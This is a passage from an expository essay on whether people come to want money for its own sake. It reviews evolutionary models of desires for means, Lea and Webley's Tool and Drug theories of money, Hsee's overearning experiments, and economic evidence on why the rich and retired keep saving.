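If wanting can grow while liking stays flat or falls, some people may chase money that brings them no pleasure when they get it. Their desire would then not be a means to a feeling, which bears on the strict hedonist's claim that a saver who loves her balance wants only the pleasant feeling it gives her. But the money would also be a poor example of an end. An addict may crave a drug, expect no pleasure from it and wish the craving would stop, and most people would hesitate to say that he values the drug for its own sake. Whether the drug is still an end for him depends on whether a person has to approve of an end at all to have it.

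### Why evolution might favour desires for means

A perfectly informed animal would need only the desire to leave as many descendants as possible. It would eat, keep warm and find a mate only as means to that end. Real animals want food and warmth directly. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, trace this to animals' limited understanding. They point out that small random mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but can hardly give it a working knowledge of vitamin A.

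In their model, an animal decides whether to take an option, such as eating food that may be dangerous to reach. It will survive with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it does not. It sees imperfect signs of both probabilities and applies the same rule to all of them, however reliable each one is. Survival has a utility of 1, and the act of eating has an extra utility *y*. If δ is the animal's estimate of *p* − *q*, it eats whenever *y* + δ is greater than zero. The best *y* makes the animal indifferent exactly when eating and abstaining are equally good for survival on average. So *y* should be zero, meaning the animal has no direct taste for eating, only if the two options really are equally good on average when the animal estimates that they are.

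In one of their examples, the animal sees *p* accurately, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true *q* is always one third, but the animal's signal of *q* is noise, so it may take *q* for anything from 0 to 1. An animal that cares only about survival will survive half the time. If it also has a direct taste for eating, worth a third as much as survival (the best value in this case), its chance rises to about 52.5 percent. The taste partly makes up for not knowing *q*, since an animal that knew *q* would survive about 55.6 percent of the time with no taste for eating at all.

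Too strong a taste for eating doesn't help. If the animal valued eating as much as survival, it would eat whatever the danger, and its chance of surviving would fall back to one half. In this model, selection favours a desire for the means as an added end with a modest weight, strong enough to correct the animal's mistakes but weak enough that it still avoids a meal likely to kill it. But selection sets that weight for the conditions in which the animal's ancestors lived, and it could be far too high under new conditions.

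In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated agents that learn from rewards. They measured each agent's evolutionary success over its whole life separately from the rewards it learned from, then looked for the rewards that led to the most success. Agents of limited ability did better when they got rewards for intermediate steps as well as for the final result. For example, if a simulated animal has to open a box before it can eat, and gets a reward only for eating, it may wander for most of its life before it finds a meal and learns anything. A small reward for opening boxes starts it learning much earlier, although it will also open empty boxes.

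Rigoli suggests a similar advantage for ends that people acquire during their lives. Planning every action back from food and safety would be too complicated, like working out every possible continuation of a chess game. It is much easier to pursue something that usually leads to good results without asking each time what it is for. Simmel had made nearly the same point about attention settling on means. But this shortcut only requires people to treat money as a goal temporarily, and they could still drop it when the reason for it disappears.

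In these models, a "means" can be a means to evolutionary success or to a person's own goal. Food helps people have descendants, but a hungry person has always wanted food for itself and never had to forget about descendants first. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, note that people in rich countries now readily have fewer children in order to consume more. In evolutionary terms they seem to have given up an end for its means, but most of them never had the goal of maximizing their descendants, so they have not lost a goal of their own or let another outweigh it. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, see no sharp line between rewards that are good in themselves and rewards that serve something further, only differences in how directly they contribute to evolutionary success. That seems right about where desires come from, but it doesn't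 explain what sustains a particular person's desire now.

Applying these models to money raises a separate problem. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection attaches a desire to a means only where the animal doesn't understand what the means is good for. If it already wants sex and knows that courtship leads to it, it needs no separate taste for courtship. People understand very well what money is good for, and coins are less than three thousand years old, so a love of money as such would have offered little advantage and had little time to evolve. Rayo and Robson treat money as fundamentally a means for creatures that understand its use. An evolved taste for stores of food is more plausible. Famines can be so rare that someone who has never seen one would underestimate the danger, and natural selection would then favour people who liked a full larder for its own sake. If people do have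 such a taste, a bank balance might appeal to it even though it isn't food.

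## Do people want money as a tool or as a drug?

Money is too recent an invention for people to have evolved an instinct for it, yet it motivates them about as strongly as food or sex. Lea and Webley thought this needed a biological explanation. They cited a 1953 experiment in which Schwab asked patients to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. The patients lasted about 45 seconds, or 75 with strong urging and sometimes hypnosis. When Schwab held out a five-dollar bill and promised it to anyone who beat their own record, they lasted 110 seconds on average. Money was clearly a strong incentive, but the patients may have wanted it only for what it would buy.

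### What counts as a drug

According to *Tool Theory*, money motivates people only because, and only to the extent that, they can exchange it for other things. Those things attract them for ordinary biological reasons. In a later chapter, Lea and Webley admitted that nobody has fully explained how money's usefulness makes it so attractive. They pointed out that dentistry is also useful, yet few people are drawn to it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the pain of dentistry also puts people off.

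According to *Drug Theory*, money also motivates people by acting on motives that evolved to secure some other benefit, without providing that benefit. Lea and Webley reached this idea by broadening the ordinary notion of a drug in steps. Morphine acts on brain receptors that exist for the body's own chemicals. Saccharin acts on the tongue, producing the sweetness of sugar without the nourishment, so they called it a perceptual drug. Cardboard discs are also perceptual drugs for male grayling butterflies, which chase them as if they were females. An erotic story doesn't look or sound like anything that could arouse people innately, and it arouses readers only because they understand it. Lea and Webley called it a cognitive drug, and they put money in the same class.

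Calling money a drug in this sense means only that it can motivate people without serving a biological function. It need not be addictive. Lea and Webley thought Drug Theory would be less attractive if money turned out not to be addictive, but would fail completely only if money never motivated people in this way.

Drug Theory also differs from the claim that money is a final end. A student who drinks coffee to stay awake before an exam wants a drug only as a means. And, as the psychologist Federico Sanabria noted in a commentary on the article, people can use money as a tool to buy crack cocaine, which does their biological fitness no good. Evidence for Drug Theory therefore shows that money has become an end only if it shows that people want money apart from anything they might do with it. Even then, money might be only an additional end, because Lea and Webley meant Drug Theory to supplement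 Tool Theory. They noted that some people sell a kidney or even a child, and concluded that in the right circumstances the money motive can overwhelm people's motives to protect their bodies and descendants. But the sellers may desperately need what the money buys, so these sales do not show that money wanted for itself outweighs older ends.

### Freud, Skinner and Marx

Lea and Webley classed many older theories of money as drug theories. Freud suggested that a child's interest in coins replaces an earlier interest in faeces, which parents are less willing to tolerate. He traced both hoarding and careless spending to this source. His theory is hard to test because it explains opposite behaviours equally well. Lea and Webley kept only the idea that an interest in money begins with small objects a child can hold.

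The psychologist B. F. Skinner described money as a *generalized reinforcer*. A chip that buys only grapes should lose its appeal once a chimpanzee has had enough grapes. Skinner argued that a token paired with food, drink and many other rewards would keep its power whatever the animal needed at the time. This would give money something like the functional autonomy that Allport described. But a person who thinks ahead will also want money when she is full, because she can spend it on something other than food. Lea and Webley added that Skinner's claim has very little support from animal research. Nearly all token experiments use a single kind of reward, and researchers have found it difficult to link a token to more than one.

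The psychologist Adrian Furnham complained that Lea and Webley forced other people's theories into their two categories, and he seems to have been right about Marx. Marx wrote of *commodity fetishism*, in which the products of human labour come to seem like independent beings with a life of their own. Lea and Webley counted this as a drug theory because a fetish attracts people without serving a function. But a worker can be mistaken about where a coin's value comes from and still want the coin only to buy bread.

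### Oddities in how people treat money

Most of the evidence for Drug Theory consists of cases where people don't treat money as a neutral medium of exchange. That is a demanding standard, because people also misjudge ordinary tools, have feelings about them and use them in unexpected ways. A reasonable version of Tool Theory should allow the same for money.

In 1947 Bruner and Goodman found that children tend to overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. Lea later found that people remembered old British coins as larger than the identical coins under their decimal names, which they had learned during a decade of rapid inflation. Lea and Webley did not see how Tool Theory could explain this. But the coins remembered as larger were the ones that had bought more, which makes sense if people think of a coin mainly in terms of its purchasing power. Remembering a coin as large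 also does not mean wanting it for itself.

*Money illusion* is the tendency to judge sums by their face value rather than by what they will buy. Suppose the woman who earns $60,000 a year can have a 5% raise while prices go up 8%, or a 1% pay cut while prices stay the same. With the raise, she would earn $63,000, which would buy only what $58,333 bought before, less than the $59,400 she would have after the cut. If she prefers the raise because the number is bigger, she is showing money illusion.

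Economists long dismissed money illusion, but experiments and surveys have since demonstrated it. Lea and Webley argued that even a partial gap between money's appeal and its purchasing power rules out a pure Tool Theory. Shafir and colleagues, who studied the illusion in surveys, thought it arises because people struggle to work with face value and purchasing power at once. If so, the woman wants money as a means but has misjudged its value, and she should change her mind when someone shows her the calculation. People make the same mistake where greed is an unlikely explanation. For example, child support payments in the United States lost value over the years partly because judges, lawyers and parents thought in face values.

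People also resist new forms of money. The British press reacted with hostility when a coin replaced the pound note in 1983, and Americans largely rejected the Susan B. Anthony dollar coin, introduced in 1979. Some of this resistance is sensible, since a new coin is of little use until shops and machines accept it. The economists Caskey and St Laurent attributed the dollar coin's failure entirely to such practical problems.

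People's behavior when money loses its value is more informative, because it resembles the test with void banknotes. Lea and Webley conceded that people lose interest in a collapsing currency very quickly. Romanowich and colleagues printed a photograph with their commentary that shows a woman in Germany in 1923 using a pile of banknotes as kindling. Lea and Webley also pointed out that people in countries with high inflation remain eager for dollars, but Tool Theory predicts that too, because dollars still buy things. They came closest to evidence of attachment to the tokens themselves with anecdotes about people who keep a few worthless coins, though some of those coins may be souvenirs.

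Young adults in Britain thought it inappropriate to give their mothers money as a gift, but found a book token much more acceptable. Economically this is strange, because cash would let the mother buy a book or anything else. Lea and Webley inferred that money affects people in ways they sometimes want to avoid. But as the psychologist David Booth pointed out in his commentary, a present is also supposed to show that the giver has thought about the person, and cash does that badly. Markman and colleagues argued that people object to paying a friend for help precisely because they see money as a tool of the market. It is also hard to see how a reluctance to give or accept money could show that anyone loves having it.

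In questionnaires about money, answers about feelings, such as whether money is good or evil, tend to group separately from answers about practical matters such as budgeting. Answers about power and prestige form another group. Lea and Webley took this as evidence that money has both tool-like and drug-like properties. But people can use money as a tool to get power and prestige, and a careful budgeter may or may not feel strongly about money. The questionnaires show that people's attitudes to money differ in several ways, but they don't show what keeps people wanting it.

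The miser is by far the best case for Drug Theory. Even an improved Tool Theory could not explain someone who hoards money with no thought of security, status or later use. Lea and Webley cited clinical work that connects miserliness with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett objected that hoarding money purely to have it is extremely rare, and that the article gave no figures on how common it is. Even a few genuine misers would show that money can become an end, but not that everybody else has a weaker form of the same motive.

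Lea and Webley acknowledged most of these difficulties. They said a critic could dismiss their findings as "a mixed bag of marginal, second-order phenomena" with separate explanations. They found no evidence for a general addiction to money behind gambling, compulsive buying and overwork. They also thought materialism, in which people seek happiness and status through wealth, probably fits an extended Tool Theory better than Drug Theory. And they accepted that someone with enough ingenuity could almost certainly stretch either theory to cover everything.

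In the later chapter, Lea and Webley added what they thought might be their strongest argument. People work hard for money even though, according to the research cited there, having more of it does little for their moment-to-moment happiness. The same is true of many addictive drugs. But the chapter also reports that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy and often spend their money on the wrong things. Someone who saves for a boat and then hardly enjoys it has misjudged a means to happiness, and need not have wanted the money for its own sake.

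### Instincts for trade and play

A drug in Lea and Webley's sense has to imitate something, and they acknowledged that their theory would be weak unless they could say what money imitates. They proposed two instincts, meaning motives found in practically all human cultures.

The first is an instinct to trade, which Lea and Webley derived from *reciprocal altruism*. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers showed how natural selection could favour helping an unrelated individual, even at some disadvantage to the helper, if the favour is likely to be returned. This works best among intelligent, long-lived animals in stable groups, and humans fit that description. Lea and Webley reasoned that people who enjoyed exchanging favours would have gained more exchange partners and been safer in hard times. In their account, money gives people the satisfaction of trading even when no real trade is taking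 place.

This idea explains fairly well why money is an awkward gift. Close relatives help each other without keeping track of who owes what, while strangers expect prompt and exact repayment. Offering money to one's mother treats her as a trading partner, and in the evolutionary past, giving up a claim to relatives' unconditional help could have been harmful.

A taste for exchange explains saving much less well. Someone who enjoys trading should enjoy spending money as well as getting it, but a miser trades as little as he can. Trader, the capuchin who handed over his chips for bread he would not eat, is a better example of such a taste. Siegfried Dewitte, a marketing researcher, raised a similar objection, that money kept in savings is no longer part of the network of favours. Lea and Webley answered that people also save to provide for their children and lend to friends. That is true,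 but those savers are using money as a tool.

Lea and Webley's other candidate is *object play*. Human childhood is long, children love small things they can handle, and they swap toys in the playground years before they have much to do with shops. Lea and Webley suggested that coins appeal to the same liking. They predicted that money might work less well as it turned into numbers on cards and in accounts, and mentioned stories of people who overspend with each new form of money. But credit cards also let people delay payment, which could lead to overspending even if the feel of coins doesn't matter. Gordon Burghardt, who had just written a book on animal play, found the argument disappointingly thin.

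Booth and the semiotician Paul Bouissac both proposed a hoarding instinct instead. Many animals store far more food than they need at the time, and laboratory rats will even hoard blocks of wood. Lea and Webley found the suggestion strange, because most people save less than they mean to and misers are unusual. Hoarding does seem too narrow to explain why people in general want money. But it is a more natural explanation for people who keep accumulating money than an instinct to trade or play.

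### Air miles, food and prizes

Drug Theory needs predictions that Tool Theory does not make, and Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace supplied one. Frequent-flyer points look like money and accumulate in accounts, but they buy very little except flights. If they have most of money's appeal as a drug but little of its use as a tool, people should overvalue them. In one British study, people were willing to pay about £23 for 100 air miles that were apparently worth £7 to £12. In New Zealand, Kemp found that people would pay a median of NZ$50 for 1,000 points that were worth about NZ$12.50 towards a cheap ticket.

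Lea and Webley welcomed this as a successful prediction, while Kemp and Grace acknowledged that nobody had tested the idea rigorously. People may not know what the points are worth, since airlines don't make it easy to work out. Points can also be worth more than average to someone close to a reward. If a traveller has 9,900 of the 10,000 miles needed for a $200 flight, the last 100 could reasonably be worth far more to her than the first 100. In a better test, researchers would tell people what the points are worth, choose people who are not close to any reward, and see whether they still overpay.

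Kemp and Grace also offered a different explanation of overwork, based on fear. Dogs that have learned to jump a hurdle to avoid a shock keep jumping long after the shocks have stopped, because a dog that always jumps never finds out that staying put is safe. Someone who works to avoid poverty may be in the same position. She might seem to love money when she is actually afraid of being poor, and her fear could last for decades even if she is never poor.

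Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe questioned the contrast between drugs and natural rewards. When people who have skipped a meal or two crave food, their brain activity resembles that of addicts awaiting a dose. But activity in the hypothalamus, a region that monitors the body's energy supply, rises only after a much longer fast. Rats restricted to about 60% of the food they would choose to eat live roughly 30% longer. Ascoli and McCabe suggested that people with plenty of food are, in a sense, addicted to it. Food and opportunities to barter were both scarce during human evolution, so it was useful to want as much of them as possible. People could want money without limit because that desire grew out of the desire to barter.

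Their argument plausibly explains why people want too much of something, but not whether they want it as a means. People who overeat want food for itself, and so do people who eat in moderation. Aristotle's person of unlimited desires wants endless money, but only for what it buys. Lea and Webley saw the commentary as a useful extension of their view, though they preferred to think that the rewards of barter give money its appeal rather than the reverse.

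The psychiatrist George Ainslie thought no special instincts were needed. People can give themselves pleasant feelings by imagining things, but they do it so readily that the feelings wear out, as daydreams do. To keep an emotion fresh, they need to tie it to events that are rare and outside their control, such as a win by their team or a find for their collection. Money works very well for this because it is hard to get and plainly matters. Ainslie knew people who were tempted to drive farther for cheaper petrol than the savings justified, just for the satisfaction of winning. He thought people value money for its own sake in the same way they value other things for their own sake, and that money differs from other prizes mainly in being so useful.

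This is the most convincing of the alternatives, partly because it explains why worthless banknotes lose their appeal. A currency that buys nothing is no longer much of a prize, so its appeal should fade soon after its usefulness does. Ainslie also held that a fully predictable income loses its value as a prize, though it remains just as useful. If so, the woman whose $20,000 goes into savings by standing order should get little thrill from it, and an unexpected $500 bonus might please her more. Her pleasure would depend on money being useful in general, but not on her planning to use it. By the standard adopted for the saver who loves her balance, that is enough to make money an end.

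Lea and Webley replied that Drug Theory becomes dangerously vague unless it is tied to particular instincts, and they doubted that money is special enough to make a good prize. Ross and Spurrett had already criticized Lea and Webley's own account as vague. They argued that sex and food are sometimes useful for survival or reproduction and sometimes not, so each is both a tool and a drug, and that the distinction explains nothing because it applies to everything. Lea and Webley agreed that their two theories are broad classes that may be hard to refute, and said researchers should test specific proposals about which older motives money acts on.

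### Money in the brain scanner

Lea and Webley cited a 2004 brain-imaging experiment by McClure and colleagues in which the prospect of immediate money activated regions associated with immediate reward. The money came as vouchers for an online bookshop, so anything the participants bought would have taken days to arrive. Lea and Webley thought this was the opposite of what Tool Theory predicts. But the result does not settle the matter, because the brain can respond immediately to something whose value still depends on what follows it, as the dopamine response to food signals shows.

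*Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (2013) later pooled 87 imaging studies with 1,452 participants and confirmed that money, food and erotic rewards all engage a common network of brain regions. Drug Theory and Tool Theory both predict this overlap. Someone choosing between a sandwich and five dollars has to compare them, and the brain may well use the same regions to do so regardless of why each is valued. The participants could presumably also spend the money they won, so their brains may have been responding to what it would buy.

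Another experiment seems at first to favour Tool Theory. In *How the brain responds to the destruction of money*, Becchio (2011) reported that watching banknotes being cut up or torn activated a network, mainly on the left side of the brain, that earlier research had linked to knowing how to use tools such as hammers and screwdrivers. The response was stronger for higher-value notes. The Psychologist pointed out that participants may simply have been upset at seeing money destroyed. Becchio's team doubted this, because they found no activity in regions usually associated with financial loss and no link between brain activity and how aroused or comfortable people said they felt.

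Even if the team was right, the participants' brains were registering what banknotes are for, and a miser who wants money for its own sake knows that too. So activity in tool regions does not show that money is only a means, and activity in reward regions does not show that it is an end.

Scanning people's brains while they won banknotes they knew were void would be more informative. If their reward regions responded as strongly as they did to valid money, even after several failed attempts to spend the notes, the result would be hard to explain with Tool Theory. The experimenters would still need to test whether participants would work for more of the notes.

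## Do people in experiments earn more than they can use?

In one set of experiments by the psychologist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues, people earned more chocolates than they could eat, although they knew they would have to leave the rest behind. The researchers called this *overearning*, which means giving up leisure to earn more than one will use. Most participants seem to have briefly lost track of what they were working for, though they behaved a little like misers.

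### Chocolates that nobody could take home

It is hard to prove that anyone overearns in ordinary life, because someone who works long hours may be saving for retirement or for her children, or may like her job. Hsee's team designed a task that removed these reasons and published the results in *Overearning* (2013). Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the procedure. In the first phase, participants listened to piano music. They could press a button to interrupt it with a brief noise like wood being sawn, and they earned a chocolate each time they had heard a certain number of noises. In the second phase, they could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked.

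High earners had to listen to 20 noises to earn each chocolate, while low earners had to listen to 120. High earners earned an average of 10.7 chocolates, compared with 2.5 for low earners. The high earners ate only 4.3 of theirs on average, so they listened to about 128 noises for chocolates they did not eat.

The high earners might have overestimated their appetite. To find a sensible target, the researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. The answer was about four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*. People evidently predict their appetite quite well when they stop to think about it.

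Hsee's team blamed *mindless accumulation*, a tendency to work until one is tired rather than until one has enough, so that people do about the same amount of work whatever it pays. Hazlitt's *Why People Work For Rewards They’ll Never Get to Enjoy* reports that high and low earners listened to about the same number of noises, but the averages fit that only loosely. Earning 10.7 chocolates takes about 215 noises at the high rate, and earning 2.5 takes 300 at the low rate. If the high earners had worked as much as the low earners, they would have had 15 chocolates. They may have eased off a little, though they needed only 80 noises to earn four chocolates.

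The researchers speculate that this tendency dates from times when people had to gather all they could to survive. Working until tired is a good rule for anyone who earns too little to have a surplus, and it served the low earners well enough. This rule resembles the evolved taste for food in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, which can also be too strong under new conditions. It differs from a taste because it determines when people stop working, not how much they want the chocolates.

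### How many do you want?

In a second experiment, the reward was jokes, because the researchers could not ethically force anyone to eat chocolate. Participants had three minutes to get through all the jokes they had earned, so each extra joke left less time for the others. The best number averaged 6.6, or about 27 seconds per joke. Participants who went straight to work earned an average of 11.3, or about 16 seconds per joke. Those who first had to say how many jokes they wanted earned an average of 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end.

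When asked how many jokes they wanted, participants named a modest number and more or less kept to it. The question should not have stopped anyone who wanted to accumulate jokes for their own sake. A miser knows that his hoard is useless and adds to it anyway, and he would presumably name a very large sum if asked how much he wanted. These participants still cared about enjoying the jokes, and they acted on that as soon as they thought about it. Simmel observed that attention naturally settles on means, and theirs apparently did so for a few minutes.

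However, the question may have done more than remind people of their purpose. Once people name a number, they have a target, and they may feel they ought to stick to it. Researchers could separate the two effects by reminding some participants that too many jokes will flash by unread, without asking them to choose a number. Even if commitment explains part of the effect, the low numbers people chose suggest that they did not want to accumulate jokes for their own sake.

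A third experiment capped some participants' earnings. Participants now earned a chocolate for every 10 noises. After 12 chocolates, some saw a message saying that they could earn no more but could still listen to noises. The others could go on earning. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working* reports that, on average, people without a cap earned about 15 chocolates and people with one earned about 9, but both groups ate about 7. The capped group also listened to fewer noises and reported being happier.

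The capped participants evidently did not enjoy the work for itself, unlike the neighbour who would refuse money to give up her trade. They don't seem to have loved accumulating chocolates either, or the cap would have frustrated them. Happiness is an imperfect guide here, because people can want something without liking it. Still, it would be odd to call something a person's end if she is happier when someone stops her from pursuing it and shows no sign of missing it.

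An average of 9 under a cap of 12 also means that some people chose to stop before they reached the cap. The group without a cap presumably included similar people, so others in that group must have earned far more than 12 to bring the average up to 15. Some people may therefore overearn a lot and others not at all.

### Points and ice cream

The computer in the first experiment showed participants a running tally of their chocolates, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why do we work much harder than necessary?* (2015). A tally gives people a number to increase, and Hsee had already found that such numbers can mislead them. In *Medium maximization* (2003), Hsee, Yu and colleagues studied *mediums*, which are tokens, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. A medium has no value in itself, yet adding one can change which outcome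 people choose.

In one experiment by Hsee and colleagues, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or slightly longer for pistachio. Others faced a similar choice, but earned points that they then exchanged for the ice cream. Suppose the shorter task earns 60 points, which buy the vanilla, and the longer one earns 100, which buy the pistachio. A student who prefers vanilla should still choose the shorter task, because the points have no use except to get ice cream. But 100 looks better than 60, so she may work longer for a flavour she likes less.

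The researchers called this an illusion of advantage. A medium can also create an illusion of certainty, as when someone is sure to earn 100 points but can exchange them only for a lottery ticket. The illusion of linearity matters most for overearning. Points keep coming at the same rate, even though each further hour of work may bring a smaller benefit than the last.

The chocolate tally went up by one every 20 noises, whether the next chocolate was the second, which the participant would enjoy, or the ninth, which she would leave behind. Similarly, the $20,000 that the woman saves each year adds as much to her savings balance at 60 as it did at 30.

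People gave up an outcome they preferred in order to get more points, but they may not have wanted the points for their own sake. A student who picks the longer task may assume that more points mean a better reward, much as people with money illusion assume that a bigger salary buys more. To find out whether she wanted the points themselves, researchers would have to repeat the banknote test with points she knew she could not exchange.

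### Do greedy people forget, or do they want more?

*When enough is not enough* (2020) reports that greedier participants overearned more in a laboratory study of 153 people with real rewards. This suggests that overearning may not be only a lapse of attention. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that greedy people overearn more because they consider the pursuit of wealth more important. They did not seem to find the work any less unpleasant. In another study, with 472 people, the greedier ones valued money more than time.

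Participants' greed scores came from a questionnaire. *The good, bad and ugly of dispositional greed* (Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2022) lists the seven statements on a widely used scale, which people rate from 1 to 5. The statements include "One can never have too much money" and "My life motto is 'more is better'". People who agree with these have practically said that they will overearn, so it isn't surprising that they do. It is more interesting that their attitude extends to rewards that are useless beyond the first few.

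This is the best evidence from these experiments that acquisition can be an added end. Greedy people may like having more of almost anything, even when they will have to leave it behind. But they may also have applied a rule that serves them well elsewhere, without noticing that it made no sense in the laboratory. Asking greedy participants beforehand how many rewards they wanted would help to distinguish these explanations. If they named a sensible number and stopped there, they had probably been inattentive, but if they went far past it, wanting more would be the better explanation.

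Greed is also different from miserliness. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans describe a study of about 4,000 Dutch adolescents in which the greedier ones had more income and spent more, but saved less often and were in debt more often. They seem to have wanted money to buy things. In *Greed*, Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans studied 2,367 Dutch people and found that the greedier ones did better economically. This came from higher household income, and greed had no clear link with personal income.

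*When enough is not enough* also provides the clearest independent support for the original finding. Its last study tested 185 people, 133 of whom came back for a second session. People overearned both times, but less the second time. This is consistent with overearning being a mistake that experience partly corrects, although the more than a quarter of participants who did not return might have behaved differently. Direct replications of the joke and cap experiments are harder to find, so the evidence that a simple question can prevent overearning comes mainly from one experiment.

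### Other reasons for working too long

Besides inattention, unpredictable rewards can keep people working. *Working Too Much for Too Little* describes an experiment in which such rewards kept people at a repetitive task even after the pay had obviously become negligible. They persisted most when the rewards were least predictable, which was also when the task caused them the most stress. Reminding them how little they were earning would presumably not have helped much, since their behaviour looks more like wanting without liking than like forgetting. Unpredictability can't explain the chocolate experiment, though, because the rate there was fixed.

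Workers may also do too much because they don't know whether they have done enough. *Overexertion of Effort under Working Time Autonomy and Feedback Provision* reports that people in a laboratory put in excess effort as a precaution when they received no feedback. For them, the extra work was a means of avoiding failure. Many employees need the same precaution, but Hsee's participants didn't because they could see their tally.

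Another motive may be status. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, examines whether people put income ahead of leisure because they compare themselves with others. University students chose between higher income and shorter hours, and their choice affected their relative income in one condition but not in the other. Perez-Truglia and Rubião, in *Is Money Overrated?*, propose that people overestimate how much extra income will satisfy them, which would lead them to work too much even if they thought carefully about it. People with either motive could work more than is good for them and still want money only as a means to something else.

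### Saving until the last round

Gechert and Siebert (2019), in *Preferences over Wealth*, ran a different experiment in which inattention was less likely. They had 180 students play a game of 20 rounds, after first answering eight questions about the rules correctly and playing a full practice game. Each round, the students received about 100 units of play money and decided how much to spend. Spending earned them real cash, but the same amount of spending earned 1%, 5% or 20% less each round, depending on the group. Savings earned no interest, so the best plan was always to spend all the money as soon as they received it.

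Even so, only 86 of them followed the best plan. Those who saved noticeable amounts lost an average of 94 cents from a possible payout of about €20. Across all the students, savings averaged 76 units when waiting cost 1% a round but only 15 units when it cost 20%. Gechert and Siebert concluded that people value holding wealth as well as spending it.

But in the final round, nearly everyone spent what they had left, as one would expect if savings were a means to an end. The students may have kept a reserve because that is prudent in ordinary life, then spent it when there were no later rounds to save for. A mild liking for a positive balance would also fit, as long as they liked the cash more. One student did keep substantial savings after the last round and went home with €3.70. A miser would do this, but a confused or careless student might too.

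### From a few minutes to thirty years

The chocolate and joke experiments each lasted one sitting, which is too short to test the slow change that Mill and Allport described, in which a means becomes an end. The overearners also gave up only some music and amusement, so the results don't show whether a love of accumulating could outweigh ends such as health or family.

It is also unusually easy to judge how many chocolates are enough, because people can imagine how many they want to eat. A woman with $400,000 in the bank can't judge how much money she needs that way, and if asked, she may start thinking about nursing homes and decide to save more. "We're not claiming our result directly applies to real life," Hsee told Chicago Booth Review, adding only that it might.

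If it does apply, many small lapses could add up. Suppose the woman accepts extra work every Saturday because it pays well, without asking what the money is for, and so rarely visits her sister. After thirty years, she has missed as many visits as someone who cares more about money than about her sister. Yet she may never have developed any new desire for money, and if somebody asked her one Friday what she wanted the next day's pay for, she might decide to visit her sister instead.

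## Do rich and retired people save because they value wealth itself?

Economists have usually assumed that people save while they earn so that they can spend after they retire. Rich people don't fit this assumption well, because they save a larger share of their income than others do and often keep accumulating until they die. Many retired people of ordinary means don't fit it either, because they spend their savings slowly or not at all. Some people in both groups may value wealth for itself. But a retired teacher and a billionaire may have different reasons for holding on to money, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

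### How much do they save?

Estimates of how much the rich save vary widely. Gindelsky and Martin (2024), in *The Polarization of Personal Saving*, estimated that in 2022 the top 1% of American households by income saved 83% of their disposable income, while the bottom tenth spent more than twice what they took in. The Economic Policy Institute's *The top 1% of the income distribution saves over 60 times* puts the top 1% at 30.6%, using a different method and averages for 2007 to 2018. Gindelsky and Martin had to combine separate surveys of income and spending. They also had little information on how much the biggest spenders spend, so they based part of that spending on assumptions.

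A single year's income can also mislead. Someone who sells a business will have a huge income that year and save most of it, even if she isn't usually thrifty. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing American households' wealth in 2022, including pensions and Social Security, with their lifetime earnings. Among households headed by someone aged 48 to 62, wealth came to about 25% of lifetime earnings for the bottom 60% of earners, 82% for the top 10%, and slightly more than 100% for the top 2%.

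Some of that wealth comes from rising prices of shares and houses. Norwegian researchers had attributed the higher saving of the rich entirely to such gains. But when Llanes and colleagues excluded unrealized gains, the top 2% still had wealth worth 71% of their lifetime earnings, compared with about 20% for the bottom 60%. They also noted that the Norwegian researchers had ranked families by wealth, which mixes people who are getting rich with people who got rich long ago and have stopped saving.

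*Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings* (2025) reports that retired Americans spend about 80% of their lifetime income, such as pensions, but only about half of their available savings. Many retirees intend to preserve their savings. In a 2020 survey cited in InvestmentNews' *Retirees spend twice as much when they have guaranteed income, research finds*, only 18% of retirees planned to spend down their financial assets, while about a third planned to keep them and live on the earnings, and about a quarter wanted them to grow.

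### Carroll's model

*Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) tested the *life-cycle model*, in which people save only to pay for their own later spending. A version with realistic risks predicted too much wealth for the typical American household and far too little for the richest. Making the simulated households much more patient did not make the model fit the data. The model also predicted that even rich people would be spending down their wealth fairly quickly by about age 80, but survey data on the richest 1% showed no noticeable decline in wealth after age 65.

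Carroll's solution was to put *wealth in the utility function*, meaning that people value holding wealth as well as consuming. A person divides her resources, *W*, between spending, *c*, and the wealth she keeps, *w*, to maximize u(c) + v(w). The important assumption is that v flattens more slowly than u, so the appeal of more wealth fades more slowly than the appeal of more spending.

For example, let u(c) = −1/c and v(w) = ln w. An extra unit of spending is worth 1/c² to her, and an extra unit of wealth is worth 1/w. She does best when the two are equal, since otherwise she could gain by moving a little money from one to the other. So w = c², and because c + w = W, she chooses c so that c + c² = W.

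| Resources (W) | Spending (c) | Wealth kept (w) | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

Her preferences are the same in every row. The share of her resources that she spends falls from a quarter to about a hundredth, but the amount she spends keeps growing. By the last row she already has nearly everything that spending can give her. Raising her spending from 3 units to 10 adds 0.23 to u, while spending all of the remaining 10,000 units would add less than 0.01. Wealth is an additional end for her, and it can take up nearly all her resources without making her value what money buys any less.

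If wealth began to outweigh her older ends, she would spend less even though her resources had not changed. If wealth became a hundred times as important to her, so that v(w) = 100 ln w, she would spend about 1 of her 110 units instead of 10. She would still value the older end, but wealth would outweigh it. We can therefore infer little about a person's priorities from a falling share of spending unless we also know whether she has become richer.

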